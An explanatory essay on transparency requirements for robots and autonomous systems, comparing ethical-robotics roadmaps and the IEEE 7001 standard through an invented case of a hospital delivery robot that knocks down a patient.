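# Transparency requirements for ethical robots and autonomous systems: what is proposed and how it can be verified

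## What is a transparent robot, and which accountability problems is transparency meant to solve?

A robot is transparent if people can find out what it did, why it did it and who is accountable for it. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, cite a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI), including robots, in which transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73. Winfield and colleagues want transparency because robots do go wrong and someone must then find out how, because users need to understand what they are dealing with, and because nobody can be held to account without it. Most of the guidelines use the word vaguely, so an example helps to clarify it.

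The case is invented. A hospital runs a delivery robot, a waist-high cabinet on wheels that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. One afternoon a linen trolley rolls into its path. The robot swerves left to avoid the trolley and knocks down a patient who is walking there with a frame. Nobody at the hospital built the robot, and nobody was steering it. Several people now have questions:

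- The patient wants to know why it hit her, whether a person was driving it from somewhere else, and whom she can complain to.
- The hospital has to decide by evening whether its other robots may keep running, so it needs to know whether the swerve was a freak event or something they will all do again.
- An investigator needs a timeline of what the sensors registered and what commands went to the wheels, and ideally of what went on inside the control program beforehand.
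- A certifier, whose job is to approve such machines for use, needs evidence from before the accident: the specification, the tests and, if the robot learned from data, where the data came from.
- A court needs most of this in a form that an expert witness can interpret, along with records of how the manufacturer managed quality and assessed risk.

The list roughly follows the five stakeholder groups in IEEE 7001, the transparency standard from the engineers' association IEEE. Winfield and colleagues described the standard when it was still a draft called P7001.

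### What the words mean

*A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) follows the International Organization for Standardization in defining a robot as a programmed machine with moving parts and some degree of autonomy, which travels, handles things or positions them. This excludes chatbots, which have no body, and 3D printers, which follow their instructions whatever happens around them. "Autonomous system" is a broader term. Winfield and colleagues use it for anything that can make its own decisions in response to some input, with more or less human intervention, so it also covers a program that recommends loans.

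This definition treats transparency as the transfer of information from the system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and presented in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. A file of raw laser readings would not be meaningful to the patient. A reassuring message that the robot "was keeping everyone safe" would not be honest, and the robot's cleaning record, even if honest and readable, would not be relevant to why it went left. Explainability is the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts.

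An older British definition of transparency is narrower. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) set out five rules in *Principles of robotics*. They drafted the rules in 2010 at a retreat of two research councils, and the rules are usually named after one of them, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). The fourth rule forbids deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users and adds that "their machine nature should be transparent". The group worried that once an owner had grown fond of a companion toy, the manufacturer could claim that the toy had needs and charge for them. They wanted to guarantee people a way to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and found this rule the hardest of the five to word. If a robot satisfied only this rule, the patient would know that a machine hit her but not why.

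Certifiers are responsible for verification and validation, which Winfield and colleagues distinguish with the questions "is this system right?" (verification) and "is this the right system?" (validation). Suppose the specification requires the delivery robot to keep half a metre from every person it detects. To verify the robot, the certifier checks that it keeps this distance. To validate it, the certifier judges whether a robot that meets this specification is fit for a ward where people step out of doorways using walking frames. The robot could pass every verification test and still knock the patient down if the specification doesn't cover people the robot fails to detect.

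Transparency is also easily confused with predictability (whether people can foresee what a robot will do) and understandability (whether they can follow why it did it). Araiza-Illan and colleagues illustrate predictability with an autonomous truck. An onlooker who knows nothing about its software can still tell that a heavy truck at speed will continue along much the same line for the next moment, perhaps a little faster or slower. Nurses might likewise have noticed that the delivery robot always passes trolleys on the left. They could then predict the swerve and keep to the right without knowing what causes it.

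The same idea applies to a robot's mistakes. Araiza-Illan and colleagues compare two systems that work out a vehicle's position. One is right 99% of the time but gives no warning when it is wrong, so it misleads the vehicle 1% of the time. The other is right only 90% of the time but flags 99% of its failures, and so misleads the vehicle in one hundredth of the remaining 10%, or 0.1%. Provided that the vehicle can stop when the warning comes, the less accurate system is the safer one. (More predictability is not always better, they add, since people who know exactly what a robot in a public place will do can take advantage of it.)

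A robot's behaviour can be hard to understand even when people have full access to its workings. Many robots now rely on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted by training on data. An engineer may have all the weights and still be unable to tell why the robot turned left. This problem came up during the drafting of IEEE 7001, and Winfield and colleagues leave open whether a system is transparent if people can inspect all its parts but cannot understand the behaviour that emerges from them. By their own definition it probably isn't, since the weights are not in a form that means much to anybody.

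### Why it is hard to find out who answers for the swerve

Araiza-Illan and colleagues define accountability as the capacity to trace decisions, actions and changes back to specific actors. Those actors are people and organisations. Boden and colleagues insist that a robot is a tool, never legally responsible for anything, and that it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. They suggest a register like Britain's car register, and mention that it would be useful in hospitals. It would give a patient a name to start from, though they accept that designers and users may share the fault.

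The first difficulty is that several parties share responsibility for a robot. The manufacturer designs and builds it, and another firm may set it up for the wards. One or the other updates it, hospital staff run it, and somebody maintains it. An over-the-air update can change how a vehicle drives, as Araiza-Illan and colleagues point out, so the robot that hit the patient may not behave like the one that the certifier approved. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on machines in disaster response, extends the chain of responsibility further, from the original concept through the choice of training data to the legal framework. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposedly new problem of responsibility for AI reduces to either this old one or the question of whether groups can be responsible.

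Machine learning creates an accountability problem beyond that of having many contributors. An investigator can find a rule that a programmer wrote, such as one to pass obstacles on the left, and ask who put it there, but a trained network contains no such line of code. Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, judged it more or less impossible to work out why a network makes a decision by examining its internal structure, though they wrote before much of the present research on that problem. Their other concern has dated less. Verification normally assumes that a system's behaviour will not change, but the behaviour of a robot that keeps learning after the tests does change. They still hold that people should be able to find out the reason for any decision such a system makes, especially a harmful one.

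Another accountability problem is who has the evidence. In 2019 a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed Naibel Benavides Leon in Florida and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post investigation, *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, reports that just after the crash the car sent Tesla's servers a snapshot of what its cameras had detected and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data. In 2024 a hacker working for them found the snapshot within minutes on a copy of the car's computer. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy", and the judge did not find sufficient evidence that the failure was intentional. In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% liable and ordered it to pay $243 million. The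 case was still on appeal in July 2026, when three state attorneys general asked the court to overturn the verdict or cut the punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

Once the snapshot was available, both sides relied on it. Tesla's lawyer argued that it proved an attentive driver had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn the driver that the road was ending. The data established what the car had detected, but the jury still had to decide whose fault the crash was.

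### Four responsibility gaps

Better information would help with some kinds of missing responsibility more than others. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people are responsible only for what they know about and control, and that they neither know nor control what learning machines will do. He concluded that society must give up either these machines or the hope of holding anyone responsible for what they do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) reply in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that this argument treats at least four problems as one, and that bureaucracies and companies created such gaps long before machines could learn.

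Matthias was describing what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the *culpability gap*, in which a machine does harm and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The programmer, the ward manager and the porter may each say, truthfully, that they could not have foreseen the swerve. Information can close the gap if someone was in fact at fault. A test log might show, for example, that the manufacturer had seen the same swerve before and shipped the robot anyway. But the records may just as well confirm that nobody could have known, and then the gap remains. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that even if a few specialists manage to make sense of a complex system long after the event, it does not follow that anyone could have predicted its behaviour beforehand, as blame requires.

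Not everyone thinks such a gap matters. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who observe that society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even when the builders took every reasonable precaution. The reply is that this comparison comes close to assuming what is in dispute, because nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable precaution for AI. That seems right, and it is also a reason to want records, because without them it is hard to learn which precautions work.

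The *moral accountability gap* concerns the ordinary questions people ask each other about why something happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain an AI system's diagnosis to a patient. The nurse who helps the patient up from the corridor floor is in the same position. Information helps most with this gap, because a nurse who has a true and understandable account of the swerve can pass it on. She also needs the time and standing to have that conversation, which no explanation tool provides.

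A publicly run hospital owes an explanation to others besides the patient. The *public accountability gap* opens when public bodies cannot explain their conduct to a forum that may question and judge them. The cause is partly technical and partly organisational and legal. Discretion has passed from officials who met citizens face to face to programmers and data analysts, often at private contractors whose work outsiders do not see. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite contractors for American welfare systems who could not or would not give the reasons for their systems' mistakes. Information would close much of this gap, but only if somebody can compel its release. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records of what autonomous software agents do, to address both this gap and culpability. It appropriately claims only that the records supply evidence that both kinds of responsibility require.

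The *active responsibility gap* concerns preventing harm, so an explanation given after the accident comes too late to address it. The people who design, manage or use the robot may not see prevention as their job, or may lack the skill or motivation for it. Training and clear duties would help more than any log, though it also helps if staff learn early what the robot cannot do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that explainability is not necessary for responsibility. A commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system, which then unlawfully kills civilians, is culpable for deploying it, however opaque it is. By the same reasoning, a hospital manager who sent the robot through a crowded ward, knowing that nobody could predict its swerves, would have no excuse.

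*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The division fits the hospital case well, because information can show who did what but cannot give anyone control that they lacked when the trolley rolled out.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

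Information can close a gap only if it is true of the robot. Suppose the hospital receives two explanations of the swerve. In one, the robot turned left because the trolley was closing in and the left side of the corridor looked clear. In the other, the control program turns left whenever it detects a trolley, regardless of the sensor readings from the left side.

The explanation that the corridor was clear sounds better because it is what a careful person would have said. If it is correct, the fault is in detection, and the hospital should ask why the sensors missed a patient with a walking frame. If the program simply turns left whether or not the way is clear, better sensors will not help, and every robot of that model may do the same. An engineer could test this by replaying the scene with the left side visibly blocked. If the robot still turns left, the clear corridor was not its reason.

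*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language-processing software, calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the decision. Post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision, can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote learns what explanations sound like, but its output may not match what happened inside the system. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing account of how the software reached it. They write that a plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst case when it has legal consequences.

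People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by listening carefully, because anyone who understood the system well enough to do so would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional tool that highlights random meaningful words when the software is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, because the nicer-looking highlights go with the correct answers, but the highlights are unrelated to how the software decided. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) applies the same caution to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because a fluent rationale is evidence that a model can write rationales but does not identify the source of a decision.

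*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as a goal of whoever gives the explanation, since they may want to justify or persuade, and concludes that pursuing it in AI is an ethical issue. A manufacturer facing a lawsuit would have an obvious interest in telling the clear-corridor story.

Perfect faithfulness is probably too much to ask. Any explanation simpler than the process it describes leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that critics will always find some input on which it fails. They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is for a given task and range of situations. The hospital, for example, doesn't need an account of the entire control program, as long as someone can establish whether the clear corridor had anything to do with the turn.

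## What do the roadmaps for ethical robotics ask for?

A roadmap for ethical robotics is a document in which researchers set out what robot makers, governments and other researchers should do next. It is not binding, but standards committees and legislators can draw on it. The four roadmaps below appeared between 2006 and 2025. The earliest hardly mentions transparency but contains two of the most concrete demands in the four.

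### A flight recorder and a number plate

In 2005 the European Robotics Research Network (EURON) funded a project to draw up a roadmap of "roboethics", a word the project's coordinator, Gianmarco Veruggio, had coined three years earlier. More than 50 scientists and technologists contributed, and much of the material came from a workshop in Genoa in early 2006. Veruggio (2006) presents the result, *EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, as a preliminary list of problems for the coming decade. It covers the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, not whether a robot could have ethics of its own.

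The roadmap lists "transparency of processes", alongside honesty and integrity, as a condition for putting a code of conduct into practice, but does not explain it further. The concrete demands are in the chapter on humanoids, the only chapter that Veruggio reproduced in a conference paper of the same year, *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*. A robot that learns from its surroundings and its own behaviour can act in ways that its designers cannot predict. Veruggio therefore asks standards committees to develop international rules for commercial robots. Each robot should have a recorder like an aircraft's black box, to document its behaviour, and an identification number like a car's. Operators should also be able to limit a robot's autonomy when nobody can guarantee that it will behave correctly.

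The patient whom the delivery robot knocked down could use the number to find the owner. The recorder would show when and how sharply the robot swerved, but it might not show why the robot went left, because a record of behaviour does not necessarily include what happened inside the control program. The recorder might also record everyone else in the corridor. Veruggio lists the conflict between privacy and traceability among the open ethical issues.

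In 2006 robotics had not yet had a dramatic case of its own, and Veruggio hoped that people in the field would think about ethics before "grievous events" forced them to.

### From principles to standards to regulation

By the time Winfield and Jirotka published their roadmap in 2018, trials of driverless-car autopilots had already killed several people. They count ten sets of ethical principles by December 2017, starting with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, with seven of them published in 2017. They found little evidence of good practice to match, so their roadmap is about how to put principles into practice.

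In the roadmaps, ethical principles lead to standards, which in turn lead to regulation. For example, ISO 13482, an international standard, turns the principle that a care robot must be safe into requirements for personal care robots, and a regulator can then refuse to license a machine that fails them. Most standards never become regulations. No law makes a manufacturer adopt the WiFi standard, though it would be commercially unwise not to. Governments can also spread a standard without legislating, by making compliance a condition of their contracts. A publicly run hospital, for instance, could refuse to buy any delivery robot that lacks a recorder.

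Winfield and Jirotka want transparency largely to build public trust. They argue that people trust airliners because certification is tough and investigators examine crashes publicly. They suggest a similar investigation branch for driverless cars, along with an "ethical black box", the robot equivalent of a flight recorder. They expect the recorder to make it much easier to discover why a robot made a decision, though it may not always reveal the reason. Without public trust, they fear, robots could be rejected as genetically modified food was in Europe in the 1990s. In the European surveys they cite, the share of people with a positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in 2014.

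They distinguish transparency of *product*, meaning the robot itself, from transparency of *process*, meaning the human work of research and development behind it. Their roadmap ends with five "pillars" of ethical governance, which mostly concern process:

- Publish an ethical code of conduct, and give employees a way to raise concerns without fear of displeasing a manager.
- Train everyone in ethics and responsible innovation. Appointing an ethics manager is not enough.
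- Practise responsible innovation, which includes involving the people a product may affect, assessing the ethical risks of every new product and acting on the results.
- Be transparent about ethical governance, for instance by publishing who sits on the ethics board, what its terms of reference are and how the company has carried out its risk assessments.
- Really value ethical governance, so that it is not a smokescreen for something else, such as maximising shareholder returns.

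An outsider can ask to see a company's code of conduct, ethics training records and risk assessments, but cannot inspect its sincerity about ethics, which Winfield and Jirotka concede is hard to demonstrate. The company could also publish all these documents and still sell a robot that swerves for reasons nobody can explain.

Winfield and Jirotka say people should always be able to find out why a robot made a decision, but they doubt that looking inside a neural network can show this. Together, these positions would keep neural networks out of any decision that might hurt someone. Winfield and Jirotka partly accept this. They point out that engineers could avoid the problem by using other kinds of algorithm, and they cite a recommendation that core public agencies stop using "black box" systems. But many robots now run on neural networks, so whether their makers can follow the principle depends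 on whether anyone can explain such networks.

### Four kinds of transparency and an index without numbers

Farooq and Iqbal (2025), in *Towards Transparent Ethical AI*, make transparency the centre of their roadmap. They are engineers at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock, and they propose four criteria for deciding whether a system is transparent:

- *Algorithmic transparency*: people can inspect and understand the system's core algorithms and how it processes data.
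- *Functional transparency*: the makers explain clearly what the system does, what its limits are and what it is for.
- *Operational transparency*: people can analyse the system's decisions in real time, while it is running.
- *Ethical transparency*: the makers disclose the ethical principles and considerations that went into its design and operation.

For the delivery robot, functional transparency might mean a manual that warns that the robot is poor at detecting people with walking frames. Ethical transparency might mean a statement of how the designers weighed the risk of hitting a trolley against the risk to people nearby. Algorithmic transparency is harder to apply because it requires people to be able to both inspect and understand the algorithm, and they can inspect a neural network without understanding it.

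Farooq and Iqbal give four reasons for wanting transparency. It lets people trace a harmful decision and hold someone accountable for it. It supports informed consent, since people have a right to understand how a robot makes decisions that affect them. It helps developers find errors and biases. It also builds public trust, which speeds up adoption.

Debugging is the most straightforward reason to require explanations, because an engineer who knows why the robot turned left can fix it. Consent is a more awkward reason, because a patient who never agreed to share a corridor with a robot still hasn't agreed after hearing an explanation. Farooq and Iqbal also limit the right to an explanation according to the decision's urgency and effect on people, privacy and security, the complexity of the decision process, and whether an understandable explanation is technically feasible. The last two conditions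 are worrying because, if complexity and infeasibility count against the right, a manufacturer owes the least explanation for the systems that people find hardest to understand.

Some of the obstacles they describe apply to all AI. Disclosure may expose private data or trade secrets, or help somebody manipulate the system, and a simplified explanation can give its audience misplaced confidence. Four more are particular to robots:

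- Robots act in real time and may keep adapting, so explanations have to keep pace.
- They combine many sensors and moving parts, which makes a decision harder to explain than one that rests on a single kind of data.
- Many do safety-critical work, where producing an explanation must not slow the response.
- They share space with people, who need to grasp what the robot is trying to do while it is doing it.

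*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, usefully separates two requirements. A robot must explain itself to its operator in plain language, and it must leave a complete record from which others can reconstruct events later. The explanation can be short, and the record can be as technical as the investigator needs. The delivery robot had perhaps a second before it hit the patient, which was too little time for anyone to read an explanation, but it could have stored the data for one. Farooq and Iqbal's operational transparency covers only what people can analyse while the robot is running.

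They make four proposals. The first is a transparency index, to which this account returns below. They would also have designers use models that people can read, such as decision trees, for critical ethical decisions, and apply explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP to neural networks. Interfaces should explain decisions in pictures, text or sound, adjust the detail to the user's expertise and let users ask questions. Under "transparency by design", a company would treat transparency as a requirement from the earliest stage, assess the ethical impact of the design and consult ethicists, users and policymakers. Farooq and Iqbal admit that each proposal has a cost. Explanation techniques may reduce a model's performance, for example, and transparency by design may slow early development. (They also report the contrary view that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones.)

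The index is the most direct proposal for verification. It would score a robot's transparency, taking into account explainability, interpretability and the accessibility of information. Standards organisations would agree benchmarks for different types of robot, and assessors would periodically test robots against them. But Farooq and Iqbal give no formula or passing threshold for the index, and they report no experiment that tried it on a robot.

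These details need to be settled from the start. Suppose the index scores each of the three factors out of ten and adds the scores. A robot that talks fluently about its choices but runs on a closed neural network might score 9 for explainability, 1 for interpretability and 5 for accessibility. Another that follows a short list of readable rules but cannot talk might score 1, 9 and 5. The patient would probably get more from the first robot and the investigator from the second, but both total 15 out of 30, so the hospital could not tell from the total which it was buying. The first robot also should not get a 9 for explainability unless somebody has checked that its explanations are true.

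Thresholds are also difficult to set. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) asked a small, mixed panel to rate, from 1 to 10, the minimum transparency that medical AI should have. The average was 6.54 for a system that informs patients and 7.71 for one concerned with treatment. But the standard deviations were typically 2 to 4 points, larger than the difference between those averages, and the paper treats the figures as "signals rather than estimates". Even a firm threshold would only record how much transparency people want, and assessors would still need a way to score a given robot. IEEE 7001, which Farooq and Iqbal do not mention, avoids a single total by setting separate levels for each group of stakeholders.

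### "A clear and truthful answer"

The most recent roadmap came out of a week-long seminar in September 2023 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Its 31 authors, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, include roboticists, philosophers and social scientists. They start from values such as dignity, safety and accountability, and derive three separate requirements from them:

- *Transparency*: all relevant parties should have access to any available information about a robot that bears on how people assess it.
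- *Understandability*: information about why a robot behaves as it does in a particular situation should be available in a form that stakeholders can understand.
- *Predictability*: all relevant parties should have whatever information they need to anticipate what a robot will do.

It makes sense to separate these, because a manufacturer could publish a complete log that no nurse can read. But since the transparency requirement covers only "available" information, a manufacturer can meet it by building a robot that records nothing. Veruggio's demand for a recorder, made 19 years earlier, is stricter in this respect.

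The meaning of understandability also changes within the roadmap. In the list it concerns why a robot acts, but in the detailed discussion it means legibility, or how confidently an observer can infer the robot's goal from what it is doing. Araiza-Illan and colleagues recommend simple ways to improve legibility, such as having the robot signal or say what it will do next. A flashing light on the left side might have prevented the patient's fall, but she still would not have known why the robot was turning.

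The roadmaps ask designers to identify the right level of understandability and predictability for each stakeholder. They note that people in factories and warehouses typically prefer robots that keep to fixed paths and stop at obstacles, even when the robots could plan a way round. A delivery robot of that kind would have stopped in front of the linen trolley.

*Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, the seminar report by Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues, summarises a talk that suggested how to measure predictability, drawing on work by Ufuk Topcu and others. They study a repeated game in which a leader, such as an autonomous car, sticks to one strategy, which may include some randomness. A follower, such as a pedestrian, has to infer the strategy from the leader's earlier moves. Topcu and colleagues define the "inferability loss" as how much worse the leader does than it would if the follower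 knew the strategy exactly. They prove an upper limit on this loss that depends on the number of interactions and on how random the strategy is, and the result favours less random strategies. They also describe a game in which the follower needs a minimum number of interactions before the loss falls to a chosen level. This is an obstacle in a hospital, where a patient may meet the robot only once.

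On transparency, Araiza-Illan and colleagues want people to know what the designers intended, how they developed and trained the software, and what safeguards they put in place. They also want people to be able to ask a robot "Why did you do that?" and expect "a clear and truthful answer". They consider this particularly important if robots are to be trustworthy.

A robot has to deserve trust, which is a different aim from winning acceptance. According to Fisher and colleagues, the seminar's working group on trust pointed out that effective advertising can make people trust a robot whether or not they have good reason to. The group thought deserving trust mattered most where full transparency is impossible. If the group is right, higher adoption is poor evidence that a transparency measure has worked.

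Clarity and truthfulness need different tests. Researchers can estimate clarity by asking people. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) presents a questionnaire called the Transparency Of Robots Scale (TOROS). The study could not fully establish that equal scores mean the same thing in every language version, though the differences it found were small. It also validated the scale with pictures and videos instead of live encounters with robots. In *SHRIMP* (2026), a study of robot task plans, participants used a seven-point scale to rate TOROS statements such as "It is clear to me what the robot does". In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), participants rated a robot's explanations of its movements on measures such as completeness, usefulness and how well they felt they understood them.

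All these ratings measure how an audience judges an explanation, so a plausible but false account of the swerve could still get the highest rating. Araiza-Illan and colleagues demand truthful answers but do not propose a way to test whether an answer is true.

The roadmaps set out the remaining work in tables of gaps. One of the urgent gaps is "operationalizing explainability, predictability, and understandability", which means making these qualities measurable. The tables list this as a short-term task for engineers and philosophers, which looks optimistic beside the other entries. A clear specification of requirements for robots, with tools for design and verification, is in the table of less immediate tasks. Another table, which gives neither a date nor anyone to do the work, includes the question of how to operationalise predictability when the robot's surroundings are themselves unpredictable.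 *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), a later project, lists comprehensibility and predictability among the things that robot benchmarks should cover. Its researchers aim for metrics that are as objective as possible, but still describe the quality of interaction as more subjective than task completion.

### Robots that report their own failures

One of the Dagstuhl examples already comes with numbers. It is the comparison of two systems that work out a vehicle's position, where the less accurate one is safer because it gives warning of most of its failures. The arithmetic is simple. If a system is right a fraction *a* of the time and flags a fraction *d* of its failures, it misleads the vehicle for this fraction of the time:

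(1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*)

The silent system is right 99% of the time and flags none of its failures, so its rate of unflagged failures is 0.01 × 1, or 1%. The system that gives warnings fails 10% of the time but leaves only 1% of those failures unflagged, so its rate is 0.10 × 0.01, or 0.1%. Fisher and colleagues report an earlier version of the example in which the second system is right 95% of the time and flags 95% of its failures, which gives 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

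A system that is right 90% of the time misleads the vehicle less often than the silent system only if it flags more than 90% of its failures. Each warning also leaves the vehicle without a usable position, so it must stop, slow down or hand over to a person. In the published example, this happens 9.9% of the time. That figure excludes false alarms. If the system also flagged 5% of its correct estimates, the vehicle would lose its position another 4.5% of the time. The best choice would be an accurate system that also flags most of its failures. One that was right 99% of the time and flagged 90% of its failures would mislead the vehicle 0.1% of the time, as in the published example, but would interrupt it far less often.

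Michael Milford, a roboticist who spoke at the seminar, calls this ability introspection. He argues that it lets a robot's performance decline gracefully and makes it easier for a person to take over. He also argues that robotics is well behind aerospace in developing it. Academic incentives may be part of the reason. Araiza-Illan and colleagues say that the system with 99% accuracy is much more likely to lead to a top publication, although the other system is more useful to many users.

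A warning of this kind is a modest form of transparency, since it gives the vehicle's operator truthful information about the state of the system. It is also unusually easy to check, because a tester can measure the vehicle's true position with a separate instrument and count the errors that came without a warning. At a rate of 0.1%, about one estimate in a thousand would have such an error, so the tester would need several thousand estimates to get a reliable figure, and that figure would hold only for conditions like those in the test. For robots in critical roles, Michael Fisher, one of the seminar's organisers, wants verification that goes beyond such probabilistic estimates.

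### Which demands can an outsider check?

The table below sorts the main demands by whether a third party could check them today. A demand counts as checkable if two competent outsiders, with access to the robot and its maker's documents, would probably reach the same verdict. In several cases they could confirm only that a document or device exists, which falls short of the roadmap's aim. A demand needs a new measure if its meaning is clear enough but nobody has agreed on a test or pass mark for robots in general. The remaining demands are too vague to check because they leave open who must understand what, or how much is enough.

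| Can a third party check it? | Demand | Who makes it | How to check it, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, today | An identification number on every robot | Veruggio | Look for the number and trace it to an owner |
| Yes, today | A recorder like an aircraft's black box | Veruggio; Winfield and Jirotka | Run the robot and compare the record with what it did; whether the record explains an accident is a harder question |
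| Yes, today | A published code of conduct, ethics training and ethical risk assessments | Winfield and Jirotka | Read the documents and training records |
| Yes, today | A statement of functions, limits and intended uses | Farooq and Iqbal | Compare the statement with the robot's performance in tests |
| Yes, today | Disclosure of ethical principles | Farooq and Iqbal | Confirm that the maker has published them, though not that they shaped the design |
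| Yes, today | Warnings when the robot loses its position | Araiza-Illan and colleagues | Count unflagged errors against an independent measurement |
| Needs a new measure | A truthful answer to "Why did you do that?" | Araiza-Illan and colleagues | A test that compares the answer with the cause of the action and works for different kinds of robot |
| Needs a new measure | A clear answer to the same question | Araiza-Illan and colleagues | Questionnaires exist, but there is no agreed pass mark, and they record only how clear the answer seems |
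| Needs a new measure | Predictability | Araiza-Illan and colleagues | Agreement on who should predict what, in which situations and how accurately |
| Needs a new measure | A transparency index | Farooq and Iqbal | A formula, a threshold and a trial on real robots |
| Too vague | Access to any available information for all relevant parties | Araiza-Illan and colleagues | A list of the information and the parties, and a duty to record it |
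| Too vague | Algorithms that people can inspect and understand | Farooq and Iqbal | Whose understanding counts, and how deep it must go |
| Too vague | Transparency from the earliest stages of design | Farooq and Iqbal | Specific steps that a company must take and document |
| Too vague | Really valuing ethical governance | Winfield and Jirotka | Any observable sign that would separate sincerity from good publicity |

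## How does IEEE 7001 turn transparency into something testable?

IEEE 7001 makes transparency testable by listing properties that a robot either has or lacks. Most ethical guidelines ask for transparency, but they disagree about what it is. For example, an expert group of the European Commission treats it as a combination of traceability, explainability and communication, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development treats it as a means of understanding and challenging what a system decides. An assessor could not test a robot against either definition. Winfield and colleagues, who helped write IEEE 7001, believe it is the first standard on transparency.

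IEEE authorised the project in December 2016, approved the standard five years later and published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). The standard covers chatbots and medical diagnosis programs as well as robots, and it includes the data that developers use to train a system. Its general principle is that people should always be able to understand how and why a system behaved as it did.

### A separate scale for each group

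Transparency has recognisable levels, although it cannot be measured directly like energy consumption. For example, an investigator may be unable to discover anything about what led to an accident, or may have a detailed timeline, with several stages in between. IEEE 7001 therefore defines a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the maximum achievable) for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each level above 0 requires a particular property, so the assessor only has to decide whether that property is demonstrably present.

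The working group also decided that the levels should push designers further rather than just describe good existing robots. Level 1 covers things that well-designed robots already have or could easily add, and each higher level is more demanding. Some of the higher levels depended on research that was still under way. The table shows the levels for users and for accident investigators.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
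|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that explains how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, and can play it back |
| 2 | The same information as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log, with dates and times, of sensor inputs, users' commands and outputs to the motors |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" in speech or on a screen | A log like that of level 2 that follows an existing open or industry standard and also records high-level decisions |
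| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | A log that also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation | Tools from the designers that help investigators visualise the log |

Most of these definitions come from Winfield and colleagues' abbreviated version, for robots, of the June 2020 draft. The draft left level 5 for users undefined, so the table uses the published standard's definition, as summarised in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025). That paper's summary of the other user levels matches the draft, except that the wording suits any autonomous system. For example, level 1 requires general information about how the system works, including any data it relies on, which need not be a manual. The paper also confirms that the published standard still requires a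 data recorder for investigators.

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also meet levels 1 to 3. The users' levels are not cumulative, so a designer may provide the level 2 simulation instead of the level 1 manual, and a robot could answer "why" questions without having a manual. An assessor therefore has to list every user level the robot meets.

For the delivery robot, a level 2 log would show the sensor readings and the command to steer left. A level 3 log would add the decision to pass the trolley on the left, but only a level 4 log would include the reason for that decision. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the same limitation in driverless cars, whose simple recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why. Level 4 is harder to build because the logger needs access to the control program's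 internal processes, which the robot's software does not normally expose to other programs.

For the public, level 1 follows a proposed "Turing Red Flag" law, under which an autonomous system should be hard to mistake for anything else and should identify itself at the start of an interaction. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data the system collects. Certifiers first need a technical specification and documents showing how the maker verified and validated the system. At higher levels, they may also need the source code, the materials to repeat the tests and details of the training data. The levels for lawyers mostly concern the company's practices, such as quality management and ethical governance.

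The patient whom the delivery robot knocked down was not using it, so she counts as a bystander. Under the bystander levels that Winfield and colleagues describe, she would learn that it was a robot and what data it had collected. But the function that answers "why did you just do that?" is on the users' scale, and the robot could meet that level by answering only hospital staff.

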